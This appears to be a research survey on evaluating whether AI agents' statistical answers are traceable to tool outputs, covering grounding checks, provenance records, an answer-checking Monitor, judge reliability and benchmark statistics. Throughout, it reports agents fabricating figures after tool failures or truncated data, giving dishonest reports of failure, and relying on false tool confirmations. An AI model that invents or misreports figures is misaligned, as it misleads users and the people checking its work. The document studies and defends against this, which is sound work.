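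Even a complete and protected log cannot prove that a tool's reply influenced the answer, because the agent may have received 19.4% from PLACES but written the same number from memory. Wang and colleagues argue that more detailed logging won't solve this problem and that an evaluator has to rerun the agent with something changed. The evaluator could have the tool return a different figure, as in ToolFailBench, and see whether the answer changes.

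## How is a reported figure traced to a tool output?

Once an evaluator has a complete record of an agent's tool calls, they look for the data behind each number in the answer. The number may appear in a tool's output or be calculated from it. Either way, the evaluator also has to check that the data describe the same place, year and measure as the answer.

### The procedure

Suppose an agent retrieves the two PLACES rows for Wayne County and replies, "In 2022, 19.4% of adults in Wayne County experienced food insecurity, or 20.3% after age adjustment." An evaluator can trace both figures in five steps:

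1. Extract each number from the answer, along with the words that describe it. Here the figures are 19.4% (raw, adults, Wayne County, 2022) and 20.3% (the same, but age-adjusted).
2. Convert the answer and the payload to the same units. An API might return 0.194 for 19.4%, or 3214567890 for "$3.2 billion".
3. Search every payload that the agent received before it answered, and note each row with a matching value.
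4. If no value matches, recompute the figure from the retrieved rows, using the calculation that the answer describes, such as a sum, an average or a difference.
5. Compare the place, year and measure in the matching row with those in the answer, and then with those in the question.

The second step needs a rule for rounding. A sensible one allows only as much difference as the last reported digit implies:

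```
match if |payload value − reported value| ≤ half a unit in the last reported digit
```

The tolerance for matching a reported figure to a tool output is half a unit in the figure's last digit, which is 0.05 percentage points for 19.4% and $50 million for "$3.2 billion". The LongDA benchmark's much looser tolerance makes more sense when an agent calculates an estimate from survey records than when it copies a published figure.

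The search in the third step works best on separate fields. In raw text, a search for "9.4" would also match "19.4", and a search for "1,234" would miss "1234".

An evaluator who recomputes an average of county rates has to weight each rate by the county's population. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 adults in one county are food insecure, and 20% of the 900,000 in another. The combined rate is 190,000 out of a million, or 19%, but the simple average of the two rates is 15%. If the agent reported 15% and the evaluator also took the simple average, the evaluator would confirm a wrong figure.

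The evaluator should recompute only the calculation stated in the answer, using the rows the answer cites. Trying every possible calculation until one fits can match an invented figure by chance. For example, a payload of 50 percentages contains 1,225 pairs. If the values are spread evenly between 0.0 and 99.9, an invented difference of 10.0 points would match at least one pair about nine times in ten.

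The two comparisons in the fifth step catch different errors. If a user asks about West Lafayette, Indiana, and the agent gives a figure for West Lafayette, Ohio, and labels it correctly, the row matches the answer but not the question. If the agent presents the Ohio figure as Indiana's, the row matches neither.

A program that extracts only numbers will skip claims without digits, such as "the rate doubled" or "the highest in the state", although these need recomputing as much as any total. A number with no match in the tool output isn't necessarily invented. In Webb's test on Census data, very few of the unmatched claims contradicted the tool output.

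### Three wrong answers that pass a simple check

An agent could swap the two Wayne County rates, giving 20.3% as the raw rate and 19.4% as the age-adjusted one. A value match accepts this answer because both numbers are in the payload. Recomputing the gap between them doesn't help either, since it is 0.9 points in both versions. The evaluator needs a label check, which compares each figure and its description with a whole row:

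```
answer:   Wayne | 2022 | food insecurity | crude        | 20.3   → no such row
payload:  Wayne | 2022 | food insecurity | crude        | 19.4
payload:  Wayne | 2022 | food insecurity | age-adjusted | 20.3
```

This check requires the agent's sentence to be in the labelled form of the top line. A language model can convert it, but any mistake in the conversion carries over into the check. A developer can avoid this problem by having the agent output each figure with its labels as well as the sentence.

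An agent in RetryRealistic added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Labels would not help here, nor would recomputing the sum from the retrieved rows, which also gives $32,000. The evaluator needs a completeness check, which compares the number of rows received with the number the service holds for the query. For the full Michigan county table in PLACES, that would be 1,000 rows received out of roughly 6,600. Even without a count from the service, the evaluator should be suspicious of a reply that contains exactly as many rows as the API's limit.

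The agent could not have corrected the total by scaling it up. Doubling $32,000 gives $64,000, which is too high because the half of the rows it received held about two thirds of the revenue. The agent had to get the missing rows or report that the table was incomplete.

An invented figure can also match by chance. There are 1,000 possible percentages with one decimal between 0.0 and 99.9. If a payload holds 500 values spread evenly over them, with repeats allowed, each value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of equalling the invented one:

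```
P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^500 ≈ 0.39
```

A value match would accept about 39% of invented percentages. The real rate is probably higher, because a model tends to invent plausible numbers and real rates cluster together. If the payload values and the invented figure all lie between 10.0 and 29.9, there are only 200 possible values and the chance of a match is about 92%.

Filtering the payload by place, year and measure before comparing values makes accidental matches less likely. In the Wayne County example, this leaves two rows and lowers the chance of an accidental match to 0.2%, or 1% in the narrower range. With large payloads, evaluators should therefore do the fifth step before the third. Filtering first matters less for long numbers, because an invented ten-digit dollar amount would almost never match by accident.

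### A formal rule for grounding

A program can apply part of this procedure to every answer. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for writing rules about an agent's trace, based on a branch of logic that deals with the order of events. One such rule might require every search to be followed at some point by a citation. Their grounding rule is:

```
grounded  ⇔  ∀ e ∈ ent(a), e ∈ out(τ)
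```

Here *a* is the final answer and *τ* is the trace. The set ent(*a*) contains every identifier, file path and number in the answer, and out(*τ*) contains those in the tool outputs. An answer is grounded if every item in ent(*a*) is also in out(*τ*), so a single unsupported number makes the whole answer ungrounded.

The rule matches values but does not check labels or completeness, so it would accept the swapped rates. If the model added the rows itself, neither the incorrect $32,000 nor the correct $48,750 would appear in a tool output, so the rule would reject both. If the agent used a calculator tool, the $32,000 would be a tool output and the rule would accept it.

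Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on questions about software rather than statistics. They gave three models tools that list folders and read files, and asked them to find where a function or class was defined in 16 collections of Python code. The test produced 1,917 usable traces. Elkoussy and Perez then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whether the tool outputs in each trace supported every factual claim in the answer.

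The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of traces. This sounds reasonable, but they mostly agreed that answers were ungrounded. The judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. A program that rejected every answer without reading it would have agreed with the judge 93.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what two unrelated graders would reach by chance:

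```
chance agreement = 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 ≈ 0.754
kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09
```

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.09 is very low. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low value to the imbalance between the two verdicts and conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Their percentages don't support that conclusion. If all three percentages describe the same traces, the rule and the judge both accepted only about 2.5% of answers. The judge therefore accepted another 3.9% that the rule rejected, more than half of all the answers it accepted. The low kappa doesn't show whether the rule or the judge was wrong, because there was no independent answer key for grounding.

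Refusals can also inflate the grounding score, because an answer that names nothing leaves nothing to look up and passes automatically. When the team told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, Gemma 4 31B's share of grounded answers rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the increase came from refusals. An agent that never answers would get a perfect score, so an evaluator should count refusals separately.

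The rule was more useful for detecting answers given from memory. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of questions correctly, but none of those answers was grounded. Across the models, correct answers fell from 52.0% for the most popular code to 24.0% for the least popular, which suggests that the models were recalling code from their training data, although popular code may also differ in size and complexity. A model could also recall a famous statistic, such as a country's latest census population, and an evaluator who checked only whether the figure was right would not notice.

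### Recording the source of each sentence

Searching the payloads after the fact leaves the evaluator to guess which row the agent used. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead train a model to record the source of each sentence as it writes the answer. Each record names the tool call, the piece of evidence in its output and how the evidence supports the sentence. For Wayne County, a record might look like this (an illustration):

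```json
{
  "sentence": "The age-adjusted rate is 0.9 points above the raw rate.",
  "provenance": [
    {"tool_turn": "PLACES_1", "evidence": "CrdPrv, 19.4", "relation": "inference"},
    {"tool_turn": "PLACES_1", "evidence": "AgeAdjPrv, 20.3", "relation": "inference"}
  ]
}
```

A sentence can repeat its evidence ("quotation"), shorten it ("compression") or draw a conclusion from it ("inference"). For statistics, an evaluator could use this relation to choose the right check, which is a value match for a quoted figure and a recalculation for an inferred one.

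The system first checks that the output has the right format and that every sentence has at least one record. It then checks that the cited call exists, that the evidence comes from that call's output and that the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. During training, a single invalid record reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero, even if the answer is correct. Each tool call that the answer never cites also lowers the reward.

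The team built the training data from existing tool-use traces. A model wrote the records, and the team removed each cited piece of evidence in turn and re-evaluated the answer. If nothing changed, they discarded the record. This tests whether the tool's reply influenced the answer, which a log can't show. However, it would discard a good source if the same figure appeared in two replies. After all the filters, 14,183 of 23,655 traces remained.

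The tasks involve images, so the agent might read text in a photo, count objects or look something up. On 2,550 test questions, versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had these results:

| Training | Correct answers | Traceability accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with tools | 26.62% | – | 5,580 |
| Tool use only | 70.94% | – | 4,949 |
| Tool use with source records | 73.56% | 77.53% | 4,034 |
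| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 93.61% | 3,486 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that their model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model with tools, by 23.80 percentage points. But Gemini had no training on these tasks, and ordinary training on tool use accounts for most of the gap. The second and last rows are a better comparison. Between them, the new method added about seven points and cut tool calls by 30%, which is still a good result because it means that source records did not reduce accuracy.

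A developer could prompt a model for such records without training it to produce them, but this test doesn't show how accurate they would be. Truthful records also have the same limit as recomputation. The agent with half a sales table could truthfully cite the rows it received and label the $32,000 an inference, and every check would pass even though half the table was missing.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

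The checks so far help an evaluator after the run, but Kaynar and colleagues used similar ones while the agent was still working. They gave RetryRealistic a Monitor, which combines a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with checking code. After the first error in a run, the Monitor reviews every step. It can instruct the agent up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. The Monitor also checks the answer when the agent submits it.

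An early version of the Monitor asked its model whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, only 46 were wrong. Another 39 were correct, and the remaining 33 were presumably honest reports of failure, which should not have been rejected either. The model was judging correctness without an answer key or any other way to verify it.

The team replaced that question with four stages, three of which are code:

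| Stage | What the Monitor checks | When it sends the answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Whether the main values in the answer appear in a tool output | None of them does |
| Surface | Whether the answer states a value at all | It doesn't, so the agent must restate its result |
| Recompute | Whether a sum, average or count agrees with the retrieved rows | The results differ |
| Drift | Whether the agent answered the question that the user asked | A language model finds a different question |

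The recompute stage runs before the grounding stage can reject anything, so a correct total isn't treated as invented just because no tool returned it. This avoids the problem AgentLTL's rule would have with the $48,750. But the grounding stage is much more lenient than AgentLTL's rule. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool outputs, so an answer with a real rate for Wayne County and an invented one for Oakland County would pass.

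An answer that fails goes back to the agent with an instruction, and the agent can revise it once. A mistaken rejection therefore does less harm than if the Monitor blocked the answer outright.

The table compares the Monitor with a short instruction for the agent to report when data is unavailable and never fabricate a value.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
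| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction only | 44.9% | 13.7% | About 40% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The full Monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The instruction alone produced more than half of the drop in fabrication with almost no overhead, but it did not help agents find the right answer.

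Much of the Monitor's benefit may have come from its advice during the run rather than from checking the final answer. The version without the drift check seems to have kept the step-by-step supervision, and the team did not test the final checks alone. A stronger model can help Llama 3.1 8B by telling it to try another file, even if nobody checks the numbers afterwards. The two Llama models did gain the most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for the smaller one and from 33% to 55% for the larger.

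Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the Monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. One reason may be that the recompute stage sometimes ran a check that didn't match the task. For example, if the agent had to convert a total into another currency, the code could compare the converted figure with the unconverted sum and reject a correct answer.

Partial data remained the hardest fault. The Monitor's step-by-step supervision starts only after an error appears in the trace, and a truncated reply contains no error. In 224 of 324 runs with partial data, the Monitor never acted. When the agent added up half a table, the total matched the retrieved rows, so it passed the recompute stage. For government APIs, the obvious fifth stage would be to compare the number of rows retrieved with the number that match the query. This would need only code and one extra query,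 provided the service reports how many rows match.

The Monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. Nearly all of the added calls came from the supervision, since the check on the final answer adds at most one.

### Letting software show the figure

An alternative is to keep the model from writing the figure at all. The designers of the IMF's StatGPT had found general chatbots unreliable for growth rates. StatGPT uses a language model only to turn the user's request into a query. Software then sends the query to an official API and shows the published value. Tebrake and colleagues say users therefore receive the exact published figure "every time". In his slides, Tebrake promises "no hallucinations" because the query runs against a database.

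The claim is believable for the number itself, because the model doesn't supply the percentage and so can't invent one. It also can't swap a raw and an age-adjusted rate if the software takes each label from the same record as the value. The query already shows where the figure came from, so there is little left to trace.

The model can still write the wrong query. Tebrake's slides list eleven indicators that could answer a request for "economic growth and inflation", including GDP, gross domestic income and several price indices. They also list twenty possible sources for these indicators. In his debt example, if a user asks for a country's debt and the model picks net instead of gross debt, StatGPT would show 97.594 instead of 123.256. Both are exact published figures, and the three decimal places might make the wrong one look more trustworthy.

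Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF's paper, warns that thin metadata can lead even a well-designed system to return the wrong series, units or time frame. A system asked for "inflation" might return whichever indicator is easiest to find. Showing the series' official name, unit and period next to the figure would help, but only users who know the difference between a price index and an inflation rate would spot the mistake.

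StatGPT's design should improve accuracy greatly over a chatbot with no data connection, but less over an agent with an MCP server. Such an agent also queries an official source, and differs from StatGPT only in that the model copies the figure into its answer. Models seldom miscopy figures in simple lookups, as the GSA pilot showed with pasted API responses. For these questions, StatGPT prevents a rare error but not the more common one of choosing the wrong data. It should help more with long tables, where a model has many figures to copy.

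A US chatbot for federal statistics combines a language model with a data retrieval system. America's DataHub (2026) credits this combination with "100% accuracy on statistical data return". If "return" means that the figure shown matches the database, software that copies the figure would be expected to score 100%, but users could still get a different figure from the one they asked for.

### Traceable answers on open data portals

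The Open Knowledge Foundation, the non-profit that created the widely used data portal software CKAN, is reluctant to let models write database queries. Its *An honest reflection on the integration of LLMs into open data portals* (April 2026) argued that nearly half of the queries written by commercial models return wrong data. It proposed that developers prepare the retrieval tools in advance and use the model only to present the results.

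The figure of one in two is probably too pessimistic for simple questions on well-organised data, since GPT-4.1 rarely went wrong in the OGD4All benchmark once it had the right datasets. Still, someone who knows the data can test each prepared tool before the public uses it. But prepared tools answer only the questions their developers thought of, and in the GSA pilot Claude sometimes gave wrong answers when no tool fitted the question.

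The foundation is testing this approach with two governments. Brazil's pilot covers parliamentary budget amendments, one of the most requested datasets on the national portal, and Uruguay's covers the national energy balance. The agencies supplied questions their users often ask as test cases. People who knew the data reviewed the answers, and the teams rewrote the tool descriptions wherever the model had misinterpreted something.

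Tracing figures can miss an unsupported explanation. In a pilot in Uruguay, an assistant asked about changes in the energy data gave "climate factors" as part of the explanation, although the dataset contains no climate data, according to Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026). Every number in such an answer could pass a value match, a recomputation and a label check, because the unsupported claim is about a cause. A system like TRACER might catch it, since the model would have to cite evidence for that sentence too. In the pilot, the reviewers had to rely on their knowledge of the dataset.

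In June 2026, the Open Knowledge Foundation's questions for user testing included how much the AI still invents after the improvements to the tools. Kannika later wrote in *Is traceability enough when AI answers questions about open data?*, a discussion on the foundation's forum, that testing had ended and the evaluation was under way. The foundation has not published error rates.

Open Knowledge Nepal, another participant in the discussion, built a similar system that does all calculations in the database and uses the model only to explain the results. It reports that this made answers more accurate, but gives no figures. It also reports that traceability alone did not win the trust of users who aren't data specialists.

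The US company datHere has the model write a Python notebook, which combines code with its results, instead of answering directly. Anyone can rerun the notebook to see whether it produces the same figure. A second model reviews the draft, and people approve it before it counts as verified. An outside service can then sign the answer, much as a runtime signs a tool receipt. The signature confirms that the answer can be reproduced from its inputs, but not that it is correct. For now, datHere offers the tool only to organisations' own staff, so that wrong answers do not reach the public.

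## How far can the scores be trusted?

A published error rate depends on who graded the answers, whether the agents encountered the fault being tested, how many different questions they faced and how closely the test resembled real use. Any of these can change the rate by ten percentage points or more, often more than the difference between two models.

### Can a judge recognise what the agent did?

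Most of the larger studies use a language model as the judge, because people can't read thousands of traces. Kaynar and colleagues tested how consistent such judges are by having Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the same 216 runs from RetryRealistic. When the labels described behaviour, such as a retry loop or drifting from the question, the two judges agreed in 67% of runs, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.58. When the judges compared the final answer with the known answer, they agreed in 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

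The behaviour labels are harder to apply consistently because they overlap. For example, an agent that retries five times and then invents a figure fits two of them. Kaynar and colleagues therefore based their main results only on the comparison with the known answer.

All three judges were Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which assigned the published labels, so they may share the same mistakes and agree on a wrong label. Sonnet disagreed with Opus on about 6% of runs. Grading errors are unlikely to explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4, but they could easily account for the 0.3-percentage-point gap between Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B.

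Sethi and colleagues compared their judge with only one person, on just 30 replies. The two agreed 94.4% of the time on questions the tool was meant to answer. With so few replies, that must be 17 of 18, and one more disagreement would have lowered the figure to 89%.

The judge did much worse when the user asked for something outside the tool's scope. It labelled ten such replies as unfaithful refusals, and the annotator confirmed none of them. The agents had correctly said that the tool couldn't provide the information. A judge can only recognise this if it has information about what the tool does. For example, if a user asks a PLACES server about food insecurity among children, "PLACES covers only adults" is an honest answer, but a judge given only the question and an empty payload might label it an unfaithful refusal.

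The study's main results exclude these questions. Only one unfaithful refusal remains with the deployment prompt, so it has little effect there. With the neutral prompt, 12 remain, and if those labels were also wrong, the dishonest rate would fall from 10.17% to 8.43%. The team tried a second judge from another model family but dropped it because it never used the unfaithful refusal label.

Automated judges can also confuse a fault in the data with a mistake by the agent. This error was common in *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that injects faults into simulated airline and retail customer service. Three people independently reviewed 120 runs, a fourth settled their disagreements, and the team compared several automated judges' verdicts with the human ones. One judge was given the exact fault and the evidence that would contradict it. It gave a verdict on 20 runs in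 which the agent encountered the fault but did not rely on it, and wrongly marked 16 of them as failures. It made the same mistake in 5 of 32 runs without a fault.

An agent that noticed a truncated table and warned the user could therefore get the same grade as one that reported a wrong total. Evaluators should include such cases when they validate a judge, because a sample with only clean runs and obvious failures would make this judge look much better than it is.

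### Did the fault reach the agent?

In 118 of RetryRealistic's 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the call that triggers the fault. In 84 of 307 runs, the partial-data fault fired but had nothing to remove, for example because the reply contained a single row. Kaynar and colleagues kept all these runs in their results.

This probably makes partial data look less harmful than they are. The published fabrication rate of 38.3% covers 324 runs, but the agent received damaged data in only 223 of them (69%). The rate is a mixture:

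```
0.383 = 0.69 × (rate with damaged data) + 0.31 × (rate without)
```

If agents never fabricated in the 101 unaffected runs, the fabrication rate with damaged data would be about 56%. If they fabricated in those runs as often as after a timeout (14.7%), the rate would be about 49%. It would be as low as 38% only if the damage made no difference.

Leaving out the runs in which the fault never fired would introduce another bias, because the agent's behaviour determines whether it fires. An agent that answers from memory without calling the tool never triggers the fault, and excluding its run would hide a serious failure. Evaluators should therefore report the rate both with and without these runs, which requires a log of which faults fired. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark whose software keeps such a log, recording the type and location of each fault separately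 from the agent's trace.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) starts each of its 100 tasks after the tool has failed, and tests only whether the model's report matches what it observed. This makes the models easy to compare, but the scores can't show whether an agent would have retried the call or found another route.

He and colleagues gave a model a faulted task only if it had first solved the same task without the fault, so a failure was less likely to mean that the task was too hard. The fault occurred in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. Stronger models faced more faulted tasks than weaker ones under this rule, so the team also compared the models on the tasks that all of them had solved without the fault.

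### What a fault-injection test can prove

If an agent reports a total from half a table, this shows that bad data can reach the user through the agent, but not that the agent ignored a warning, since it may never have seen one. To show that an agent ignored a warning, He and colleagues argue, an evaluator has to establish that valid evidence against the faulty data was visible to the agent before it first used the data.

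In one of their tests, an airline agent tries to change a booking and the tool reports success, but the booking stays the same. The agent can find this out by looking up the booking again. The team recorded whether it did so before or after it first relied on the change, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been moved. The last column below is partly derived from the published totals, and two of the counts could be off by one.

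| Model | Runs | Saw the unchanged booking first | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but they had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed every time, but it never checked for contradictory evidence, so its runs can't be used to judge how it handles such evidence. DeepSeek Flash often checked and still gave the wrong answer, so the two models need different remedies.

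How often the agents checked a booking also depended heavily on the interface. When the team removed a cue to read the booking back, the number of runs in which the agent did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. This kind of test therefore measures the failure rate of a model together with its tools and instructions, so a developer who changes a tool description may need to repeat the test.

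In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent found the evidence late, it no longer stood by its false claim at the end. An evaluator who grades only the last message would count these runs as recoveries, although a user might already have acted on the claim.

The same reasoning limits what RetryRealistic shows about partial data. Its results are good evidence that agents pass incomplete data on to users, but weaker evidence that agents disregard signs of incompleteness, because the testbed doesn't record whether the agent saw any. An evaluator running a test on PLACES could record this by checking whether the agent, before it answered, had received a row count that contradicted the truncated table.

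### How many independent questions were there?

In the pilot by Mendoza and colleagues, Claude's score of 89.5% on USAspending with the server means 17 correct answers out of 19. A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates would be reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

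Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. These are the intervals for the GSA pilot's results with Claude:

| Test | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| USAspending, with the server | 17 of 19 | 69% to 97% |
| USAspending, without the server | 7 of 19 | 19% to 59% |
| USAspending, with the server, no methodology questions | 10 of 12 | 55% to 95% |
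| PLACES, with the server | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |

The intervals with and without the server don't overlap, so there is strong evidence that the server helped. Claude's accuracy with the server is much less certain. The intervals also assume that the questions were a random sample of what users ask, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Asking each question several times doesn't solve this. If Claude can find the Arkansas county with the highest rate of dental visits once, it can probably do so again. Ten repeats show whether its answer is stable, but they say little about how it would handle a different question. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set of repeated trials is worth:

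```
effective number = trials / (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)
```

Ten questions asked ten times each give 100 trials. If repeats of the same question always have the same outcome, their correlation is 1 and the trials are equivalent to ten independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 18. For the perfect PLACES score, the lower end of the interval is 96% if the trials are treated as 100 independent successes and 72% if they are treated as ten.

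Different questions can also be too similar to count separately. Sethi and colleagues used 688 questions, but those in the same domain share a tool description and a question template. The team therefore resampled whole domains, drawing 16 at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the dishonest rate. They did this 4,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

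For the deployment prompt's rate of 14.10%, this gave an interval of 8.05% to 20.75%. Treating the 688 questions as independent would give about 11.7% to 16.9%, which is less than half as wide. By this measure, the questions carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. The benefit of the status line is still clear, because nearly all the replies that changed got better.

Resampling can't show how uncertain a rate is when every result is the same. The model was honest about all 172 signalled failures, so every resample would give a dishonest rate of zero. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 172 extends to 2.2%, and even this treats the questions as independent. An operator handling millions of requests shouldn't assume that an error message always prevents an invented figure.

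Kaynar and colleagues give no confidence intervals for RetryRealistic. Its 2,100 runs come from 30 tasks, each repeated with different agents, faults and random seeds. Partial data caused the most fabrication in all four agents, so that finding is probably reliable. The ranking of the other faults is much less certain, because a few unusual tasks could change it.

### From invented systems to government services

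Sethi and colleagues used fictional data, which makes fabrication easy to identify but prevents a model from answering from memory, as it might with official statistics. When a lookup of the US unemployment rate fails, a model may well recall a plausible value, and sometimes the correct one. The fabrication rates for invented accounts could therefore be too low for well-known statistics. They may be closer to the true rate for an obscure county measure, which a model is unlikely to have memorized.

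Their tools also failed every time. To estimate how often a real user would get a dishonest reply, an operator would need to know how often the service fails without a signal:

```
dishonest replies per lookup = P(unsignalled failure) × P(dishonest reply, given that failure)
```

With the deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies after 18.8% of unsignalled failures. If 1% of lookups failed this way, users would get about two dishonest replies per 1,000 lookups, and if 10% did, they would get about 19. The number would also depend on the kinds of failure. None of the agent studies measured how often government data services have unsignalled failures or what kinds they have, so the studies' rates can't be converted into the risk for someone using FRED or USAspending.

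An audit could supply the missing number. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) used a language model to check 63 tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for AI agents. People then repeated 198 test cases for 15 randomly chosen tools by hand, checking the original website to see whether the data existed. The paper reports only the results they verified. An agency could do the same with questions whose answers its staff can look up.

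### Newer models

Most of the detailed failure rates come from small or older models, but a developer can't assume that a newer model will do better. In the booking test, GPT-5.6 Luna relied on the false report in one of 29 runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in all 25.

Another test by He and colleagues is closer to looking up a statistic, because the fault changes a value in the reply. The tool returned a flight booking with the return date moved to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, so the agent could have found the contradiction without another call. Across all five models, the agent used the impossible date in all 149 runs. When the fault instead changed the payment type so that it no longer matched the payment's identifier, the agent used the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs (59%).

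These results suggest that recent models can still overlook an inconsistency in the data they receive. An agent might similarly report a row labelled 2020 as the figure for 2022. But the agents tested were handling customer requests and had no particular reason to check the dates. Telling them to compare the year in each row with the year in the question might help considerably. Each kind of fault also involved only 30 cases.

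In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a structured reporting policy was associated with far fewer false claims of success across 3,600 responses from six models, and the models still gave useful responses at a high rate when the task was blocked. This is consistent with Sethi and colleagues' findings on the status line. However, the responses cover only 100 tasks, with 36 responses to each, so the evidence is closer in size to 100 cases than to 3,600.

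### Do benchmarks meet public-sector needs?

Even a precise score may leave out what an agency needs to know. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, a 2026 conference paper by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, uses research on public administration to set minimum criteria for benchmarks. Under these criteria, a benchmark's tasks should be realistic, specific to the public sector and dependent on one another, as the steps of an office procedure are. The benchmark should also report cost and fairness as well as accuracy.

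The team collected more than 1,300 papers and used a language model to sort them. Of 518 agent benchmarks, 308 were realistic. Of those 308, 94 also had connected tasks, and eight of the 94 were specific to the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. They covered subjects such as court administration, climate finance and logistics, so even the closest matches didn't test the retrieval of official statistics.

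The exact counts are uncertain because the language model and the human reviewers often disagreed about which benchmarks had connected tasks. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.63 between the human reviewers. In the checked sample, the model also classified fewer benchmarks as public-sector work than people did, so it may have missed some relevant ones. The main conclusion is more robust. Only one of the 518 benchmarks reported both cost and fairness, so at most one could have met every criterion, unless the model missed such reporting elsewhere.

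The GSA pilot meets some of these criteria, since it used real agency data and based its questions partly on what USAspending's users ask. But its questions were independent of one another, and Mendoza and colleagues reported neither the cost per answer nor how accuracy varied between groups. For official statistics, fairness could include whether an agent is as accurate for small rural counties as for large cities. Small places are more likely to share a name with another place, and their estimates often have wider margins of error. An agent could score 95% overall even if most of its errors were about small places.
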